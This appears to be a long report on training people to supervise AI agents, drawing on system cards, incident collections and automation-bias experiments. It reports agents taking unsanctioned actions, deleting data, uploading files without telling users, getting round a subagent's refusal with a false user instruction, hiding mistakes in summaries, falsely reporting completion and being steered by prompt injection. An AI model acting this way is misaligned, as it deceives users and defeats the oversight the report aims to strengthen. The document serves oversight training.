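AISI discovered the behaviour when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and all the runs had stopped within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The first sign may be a network alert, a bill or a complaint, so operators should learn to ask whether an agent could be the cause. They also need to take strangers' suspicions seriously. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public had been suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

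Actions outside the task are usually more mundane. In one of the OpenAI cases, a user asked for the names of large lakes. The model had the right answer, but the user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the internet to cite as one. The user had not authorised the upload, and the model didn't tell them about it. Deleting data, sending it elsewhere, spending money, contacting people and using passwords or keys should each need explicit permission.

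Unauthorised deletion is the most obvious sign. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects reports that a coding model deleted users' files and entire databases without consent. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is better evidence of what to watch for than of why the deletions happened.

Repeated attempts are normal after a lost connection but worrying after a refusal. In one case from the system card, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) refused to review some code because the user hadn't ordered it. The main agent then started another subagent and presented its own instruction as the user's. In the log, a supervisor would see a refusal followed by a new attempt with a different justification, whereas a plain retry would normally repeat the same request.

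Spotting loops depends heavily on knowing what is normal. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, some of whom took unusually long runs or many turns of conversation as a sign that something was wrong. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things". A run can also be long because the task is large, so the supervisor should check whether the last few steps changed a file, passed a new test or produced new information.

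Text in a document or web page can steer an agent, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. A user who asked for a summary of the inbox might notice only that the agent was sending mail. On one benchmark of known attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer. A stronger attacker that had practised on the same coding scenarios succeeded in 12.80% of attempts even with an added safeguard. Supervisors will therefore probably see few successful attacks, but they can't leave detection to the software. They also shouldn't ask a second agent with the same access to read the suspicious document.

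Asking the agent why it did something is a poor check for any of these signs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the AISI exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. AISI (2026) thinks such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. A supervisor should compare the agent's explanation with its log and permissions.

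### Revising the list when the model changes

A new model can make a syllabus out of date. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished, but that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 and was slightly more likely to bypass human approval. A team moving from Opus 5 should probably spend less training time on false reports and more on approvals.

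Training should keep covering signs that become rarer. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found agents using their working summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. If customers see a similar fall, supervisors will get less practice at spotting this sign in ordinary work and may need more practice in training.

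System cards are a good source for revisions, but they are incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught some recent incidents, and that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. The rate of unsanctioned actions also differed widely between models in the AISI exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 across the other five models.

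Trainers can find more cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. It also includes cases from METR's own evaluations, which METR chose because they were interesting, so these are more useful for showing trainees what a fault looks like than for estimating how often it occurs.

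When a model changes, an operator could rerun a dozen ordinary tasks, update the record of normal behaviour and read the new system card, then issue a new dated version of the list. The operator should also reconsider what the system is allowed to do. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

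### What users, operators and responders each need

Users should learn the signs that appear in a single session, mainly invented sources, excessive agreement, false reports of completion and actions they didn't ask for. The best checks are opening the source and trying the result. Users don't need to learn about drift because they don't have the data to detect it. When they notice a sign, they should first stop relying on the output, end the session if the system is still acting, and save what they saw.

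Operators need all of that, as well as the record of normal behaviour and the signs that appear only in logs or across many sessions. They should practise on real logs. A good exercise would use a 200-step log containing one harmless retry and one attempt to get around a refusal. Operators of decision aids also need enough arithmetic to tell a bad week from a trend.

Responders work from other people's reports, so they need to know the harmless events well enough to ask the question that would show whether a report describes one, such as whether the refusal meant "not available" or "not allowed". They also need to look for the same fault elsewhere. After finding one bad run, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. The York guidance says that staff should know in advance what state the system will be in after they take over,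 and what conditions must be met before it resumes.

In the lake case, the user would see a link to an unfamiliar website and should ask where it came from. An operator would see an upload in the log and search other sessions for more uploads. A responder would decide whether to block uploads for every agent and determine whether anyone's private data had left the company.

### A one-page guide for supervising a coding agent

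In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers rarely watched an agent live, which suggests that a guide to abnormal behaviour should put most checks at the end of a run. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track and had to stop it and start again. Many relied on shortcuts when reviewing the work, such as trusting that the agent had followed its plan, taking passed tests as proof, or skimming. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language new to them, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another felt safer when two agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

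The guide below is for an imaginary team, which would have taken the numbers from its own records.

In an example guide to supervising a coding agent, reviewed on 1 October, usual runs take 3 to 18 minutes, change up to 12 files, and contact only the team's code host and the package library. Before a run, the operator writes down what the agent may change and what it must not touch, and gives it a task small enough to test separately. The operator doesn't have to watch every step, but looks at the log if a run passes 20 minutes or an alert arrives. If the last five steps changed nothing and no slow service explains it, the operator stops the run, corrects the instructions and starts again. The operator stops the agent at once if it deletes data, sends files elsewhere, contacts anyone, uses a password or key without permission, tries another route after "not allowed", or follows instructions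 that can't be traced to the team. In those cases, the operator calls the duty engineer and doesn't restart the agent. When a run finishes, the operator looks first at the list of changed files and finds out why any unexpected file is there, then runs the current version and tries one case that the agent's tests don't cover. The operator also reads the changes as well as the summary, or asks someone who knows the language to do so, and reviews all the changes again after each fix because the agent may have altered something else. If something is wrong, the operator saves the request, the log and the changed files before undoing anything, and reports what they saw and when. After a model update, operators don't use the guide until the team lead has revised it.

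There is little evidence for these choices. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Item 2 would be unsafe for an agent that works overnight with access to the internet. A team using such an agent would need automatic alerts and someone on duty to respond to them.

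## Why people miss abnormal behaviour

A supervisor who knows every listed warning sign can still let a faulty output through, either because they don't see the fault or because they half notice it and decide it isn't worth raising. Training can fix one of these problems while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. Psychologists distinguish the two using signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker) proposes applying to people who oversee AI.

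### Seeing a fault and speaking up

Suppose a reviewer reads an AI system's outputs one at a time and judges how wrong each one looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer flags every output that looks worse than their threshold. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm.

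Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, wherever they set the threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who flags outputs at random has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, which makes d′ zero.

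Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The z values are 0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer catches 8 and misses 2, but also flags about 50 of the 990 sound outputs. Whoever receives these 58 or so flags will find that about six in seven are false alarms, even though the reviewer is fairly good at the job.

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 outputs if the reviewer changes.

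| Reviewer | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 |
| Quicker to speak up | 2.5 | 90% | 11% | 9 | 113 |
| Slower to speak up | 2.5 | 56% | 1% | 5 or 6 | 10 |
| Better at telling faulty from sound | 3.0 | 91% | 5% | 9 | 50 |

Telling staff to report anything odd mainly lowers their threshold for reporting. In this example, they catch one more fault but raise about 63 more false alarms. If a responder spends ten minutes on each false alarm, catching the extra fault takes over ten hours of work. That is worthwhile if the fault would have deleted a customer database, but far too long to spend on a clumsy sentence in a letter.

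Raising people's sensitivity, their ability to tell abnormal behaviour from normal, takes more effort at the start than making them readier to report problems. They have to learn the subject, practise on cases with known answers and spend longer on each check. A trainer who measures only the hit rate can't tell whether sensitivity or readiness to report has changed, so a course that only frightened people into reporting more would look like a success. Experiments on simulated control systems and trials with physicians have examined the effects of practice with failures.

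A high threshold can also be a sensible response to rare faults. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who catches 80% of the faults makes about 52 mistakes per 1,000 outputs. If they think a miss is as bad as a false alarm, they should raise their threshold until they catch only 27% of the faults. They would then make about 8 mistakes, nearly all of them misses. A reviewer who keeps catching 80% is acting as if a miss were about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Employers should therefore tell reviewers roughly how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, or reviewers will have to guess.

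### Rare faults are easier to miss

People seem to raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered pictures. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

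Experts, too, are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that readers of breast scans missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, so the difference can't be because the cancers were harder to see in the clinic.

The threshold explains part of the effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets become rare, people have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there. In the table above, this is the move from the first reviewer to the third. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguish the threshold for calling something a target from the decision about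 when to stop looking. A supervisor who stops after reading an agent's summary can't flag a fault in the ninth file, however willing they are to speak up.

Some misses have simpler causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people had often seen the rare target but answered too quickly, and that they could catch these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. This supports letting people take back an approval. Haste probably isn't the whole explanation, because the tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to remove from more difficult searches, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and mainly attributed the misses to drifting attention. If this is right, shorter shifts may help more than another lesson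 on what faults look like.

People who are good at catching faults overall can still miss the rarest types. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a coding agent might make some kind of mistake in one run out of 20 but send a private file to a stranger in only one out of 5,000. Its supervisor could catch most of the mistakes and still miss the leaked file.

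These findings come from picture searches, which are a different kind of work from reading a change to twelve files of code. Rarity may also not always raise people's threshold for flagging something. In some experiments, people who saw fewer clear examples of a category began to count milder ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools studies to examine how feedback affects this shift. Not all AI faults are rare. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of coding agents' work reports, so rarity can't explain why people miss those.

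Early results are mixed on planting faults to make them less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies for rarity, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than a second reader.

### A coding experiment with silent faults

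Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people supervising a coding agent on six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct piece of code, one with a silent fault and one with a visible fault, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed an automatic check. Code with a silent fault passed this check, while code with a visible fault failed it and a comment explained what was wrong. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

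In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose it.

Participants resolved the silent fault in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51.4%). They usually did not realise when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

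In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent fault, participants tried to check beyond running the compulsory check, but there were still 43 failures.

| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| They checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but the fault was elsewhere | 5 |
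| They produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks, and advice to "always check the output" would do little to prevent them. Training could teach people to pick a requirement, ask what the code would do if the agent had got it wrong, and try a case where correct and incorrect code would give different results. One participant did this after noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, and the code failed.

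Knowledge of programming seemed to help. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the view that supervisors need training in the work itself, and it suggests that heavy users of agents will not necessarily be good at supervising them.

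Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something, but their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen people who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale in the task where they caught the fault. Asking supervisors whether they checked more or less carefully than usual may therefore be better than asking how sure they are.

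Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the fault (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, so an employer who judges attention by keyboard activity could easily mistake attentive workers for inattentive ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would catch a fault.

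### Why the second round went better

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the second round. The feedback may be why they did better, but there was no comparison group without it, so familiarity with the tasks and tools could have produced some or all of the gain.

The resolution rate is also only a hit rate, so it doesn't show whether sensitivity rose or the threshold fell. One participant said that a failure in the first round made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly, which sounds like a lower threshold. But participants made additional checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, and their confidence hardly changed. They recognised the fault in 54.3% of tasks in the second round, up from 30.6% in the first, which suggests that their checks and their reading of the results had improved.

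The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If this pattern held, a supervisor who had just seen an agent crash would return to casual checking after a single good run.

It is too early to rely on this. Only six people contributed to the 9.1%, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Seeing a visible failure also did not help overall. Participants caught 38.9% of silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The counts for the two groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, which is lower than both of these percentages but doesn't change the conclusion. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap between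 the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

All the percentages depend on the faults that the researchers chose. Two out of three pieces of code in the experiment were faulty, a far higher rate than most supervisors will meet, and the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss more silent faults at work. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if it mattered.

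### How people supervise when the job is unclear

Supervisors also miss faults because they spend their time on the wrong work. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience had to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading the answers by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated or useless. One said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they had fallen back into old habits.

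They therefore proposed looking at fewer, better-chosen answers: those with no marks or full marks, unusual ones, and borderline cases where a mistake by the AI would make a student fail. Good selection helps because faults are less rare among the outputs that people read. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example contain 8 of the 10 faults. The same reviewer, reading only those 200, would catch 6 or 7 faults and raise about 10 false alarms, instead of catching 8 and raising 50. The reviewer would also save four-fifths of their time and could use some of it to check a random sample of the other outputs, in case the selection was missing something.

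It is easy to choose the wrong cases to check. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, but this would leave its confident mistakes until last. The workshops also didn't measure how many grading errors anyone caught. Their best lesson is probably that trainers need to tell people what the job is, including how many cases to read, which ones and when to stop. The participants wanted the screen to make this clear too. Two of the four groups left out the usual choice to accept or reject each test, because it encourages people to go through every one.

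Professional developers have had longer to work out how to supervise agents, and the 17 whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their supervision before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others wrote the plan with the agent or split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. This preparation prevents some faults and makes the rest easier to see, and it doesn't require anyone to stay alert for hours.

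The developers also checked code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. They found it hard to read code they hadn't written. One spent quite a bit of time trying to understand a program just to change something as small as the font size. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts, such as trusting passed tests, as necessary because there was more material than anyone could read. That seems fair for a demonstration but much less so for a payment system. Interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

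### Does the design defeat the training?

Training helps only if supervisors have the time and skill to use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents reduce both. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent keeps asking for approval, and after a while people stop reading what they approve. It also produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them. Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies too, because the agent does the work. Because developers commonly train models on human feedback, careless supervision could also affect how later systems behave.

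A stronger version of the argument is that no amount of training can make up for a lack of time to check. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds, so one person can check only 120 of them. Even a reviewer who spots every fault in the actions they check will catch only 30% of all faults on average if they pick actions at random.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute when someone tries to watch everything live. The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on many fields, including early findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which are weak evidence about operators supervising agents. Their paper also relies on the developer interviews that Passi helped to analyse, so the two papers aren't independent.

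To improve supervision, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and make it easier for supervisors who lose track of what an agent is doing to catch up. They also say employers should rotate supervisors, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't by itself improve the outcome, and says oversight has to be carefully structured.

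The natural reply to the argument is that people need fewer decisions and better evidence for each. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested the claim about evidence in three small studies of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, 12 people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket held two.

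The researchers then tested three kinds of summary with another 12 people. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A list of the task's requirements, with evidence for each, did best.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around such a list. The display also showed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants used both the old and new displays to judge answers, half of which were wrong. They took about 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new display and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

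Even that small gain came only from fewer false alarms. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display and raised two fewer false alarms with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The green ticks may have been part of the problem, because the researchers based the list on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly judged that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A supervisor checking the aquarium answer would do better with sources independent of the agent, such as the aquarium's own price page and a calculator, and training can teach people to look for them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily noticed faults when a check outside the agent's control had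 failed.

The case for checkpoints rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If the agent that takes 400 actions an hour has to stop for approval only before it deletes data, spends money or contacts someone, it might stop six times in that hour. The supervisor could spend five minutes on each request and still have half an hour for other work. But they would not see a wrong figure the agent copied in its third step unless one of those requests depended on it.

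## Whether practice with failures makes people better at catching them

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

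Taken literally, this means only that training never removes automation bias completely. Training could still halve the number of errors, which would make it well worthwhile. In experiments at Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin, practice with an automated aid that sometimes failed reduced errors substantially.

### A simulated spacecraft

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. A software aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes. Operators also have to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at random, so checking competes with other work.

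Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. The researchers therefore know which readings each person looked at and, because every fault has its own symptoms, which ones they should have looked at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses.

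Participants learned to find faults by hand before they were given the aid, so any who later accepted a wrong diagnosis were unlikely to have done so because they didn't understand the system.

### False diagnoses and missed alarms

In the first laboratory experiments, some trainees met wrong diagnoses while learning to use a diagnostic aid for a spacecraft, and others were only told that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they checked the spacecraft no more than the others did, although the aid might have missed one. The exposure didn't fully protect trainees from following false diagnoses either. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one of these early experiments followed a false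 diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses faults, with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group and missed two of the ten for the other group. These trainees recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the record after each 20-minute unit. Because the exposed group had both the failures and feedback on them, the experiment can't show whether the failures alone would have been enough.

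Participants then supervised the spacecraft for 100 minutes. The aid correctly handled nine faults in a row but did not detect the tenth. Of the people who had only received a warning, 80% (apparently 8 of 10) also missed it, compared with 18.2% (apparently 2 of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. With groups this small, the true gap could be much narrower or wider, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The group that had experienced missed alarms had also checked more often, opening about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, compared with about 14 for the warned group.

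When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22.2% of the warned group failed to notice it, close to the exposed group's 18.2%. The warned group had apparently learned from one miss during the test what the exposed group had learned in training, but in a hospital, that first miss could leave a patient's bleed undetected.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of participants followed the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had missed two faults for everyone, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the training. The first nine faults are better evidence, because the aid had not yet failed anyone in the test. During those faults, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to the diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms made people watch the aid more closely when it raised no alarm, but there was no detectable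 sign in this 23-person experiment that it made them more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses.

### Distrust of one function at a time

Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust only the function they saw fail. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because an operator who knows which parts are unreliable can save effort on the rest. But they acknowledge that Muir and Moray (1996) found distrust spreading from one function to another, so trainers can't count on either result.

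Suppose a hospital trains radiologists only on scans where the AI tool marked a healthy region as a bleed. They may learn to look hard at every mark, which guards against commission errors (accepting a false mark). But they could still pass over scans with no marks, and so make as many omission errors (overlooking a bleed the tool missed) as before. Training only on missed bleeds would leave them open to commission errors instead.

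A language model doesn't have separate alarm and diagnosis functions, but the people who supervise one still rely on it in several ways. A developer relies on a coding agent to write working code, report honestly on what it did, stay within its permissions and ask for help when it is stuck. If the lesson from AutoCAMS carries over, a developer who has caught an agent in a false report will read the next report more carefully but may never think to check which files it opened. Nobody has tested this in AutoCAMS or a similar system, but a course that stages only invented citations, the easiest failure to stage, probably wouldn't prepare people well for other failures.

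### One early failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how good and bad experiences with an aid add up over time. They recruited 88 engineering students, gave them two practice sessions, and accepted only those who could diagnose faults by hand. In this version, the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers told all participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it.

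The first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half of the participants. Anyone who accepted a wrong diagnosis could soon find out, because the alarm stayed red. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many of the 22 people in each group followed that final diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
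| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

Overall, 20.4% of people who had not experienced an earlier failure made the commission error, compared with 4.5% of those who had. A single bad experience seems to have prevented about three-quarters of the errors that people still made despite a warning. People with an earlier failure also checked more. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no detectably longer.

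Nearly all of the benefit in the table comes from the groups that met the final failure after five correct diagnoses. Between the groups that met it after 20, the difference was one person. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but the counts are too small to show whether the benefit faded or lasted.

The early and late failures were of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't test whether exposure to one kind of failure protects against another. Participants also had a red alarm to alert them to failures, whereas someone who accepts a false work report from a coding agent may not find out for weeks, if ever, and so may learn nothing from it. Staged failures in training can make up for this because the trainer knows about the failure and can reveal it.

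### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers asked them right after they decided, four couldn't correctly say what they had seen. Three of those four reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, although it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why.

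An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed the same pattern on a larger scale. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 participants followed it, even though 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. People who rejected the diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading that didn't fit. Those who accepted it spent about as long as they did when the aid was right. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, much like Bainbridge's operators with their logs.

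This limits what exposure to failures can achieve, at least if it mainly makes people check more. It also makes training harder to assess. A trainer who looked only at the log would have given full marks for checking to five of the 11 people who answered wrongly. Asking trainees what a reading was, and whether it fits the diagnosis, would show in a few seconds whether they had understood what they checked.

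### Physicians and planted errors

AutoCAMS participants were students working with a machine for a few hours. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in it had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

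Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

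If those averages cover all six cases, and the three sound recommendations did not lower scores, then the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because both groups had taken the course and the researchers randomised only the advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it did nothing, and if they would have lost 10, it made matters worse. To find out, researchers would need two more groups of doctors without the training, one given sound advice and the other flawed advice.

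The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable after training in general AI literacy. That training may have included exercises with wrong answers, but the trial wasn't designed to test the effect of practising with failures.

Experience in the work itself seems to protect people better, though not fully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A trainer who tested both groups only with correct suggestions would have seen almost no difference between them.

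### Cues at the moment of decision

If trained people still follow wrong advice, the tool could warn them when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw two cues. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a score and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from ratings by three language models from different families.

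Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and checking a traffic light takes a doctor much less time than a 20-hour course. But the interval ranges from a barely useful improvement to a very useful one, and the trial tested both cues together, so its results don't show which one helped. I suspect it was the traffic light, because a doctor can't use a general accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

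The light still needs to be tested on ordinary errors before doctors rely on it. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors into the recommendations, and other language models may spot such errors more easily than mistakes that models tend to share. When all three models agree with a wrong answer, the doctor sees a reassuring light. The green ticks in the web-agent experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the same weakness.

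### Training as the thing under test

The AutoCAMS experiments compared people who had experienced failures with people who hadn't, so they can show the effect of that exposure. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for general AI literacy, with 274 adults in the United States. One group watched a video about the history of AI. The other group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. They were also given short explanations of ideas such as hallucination.

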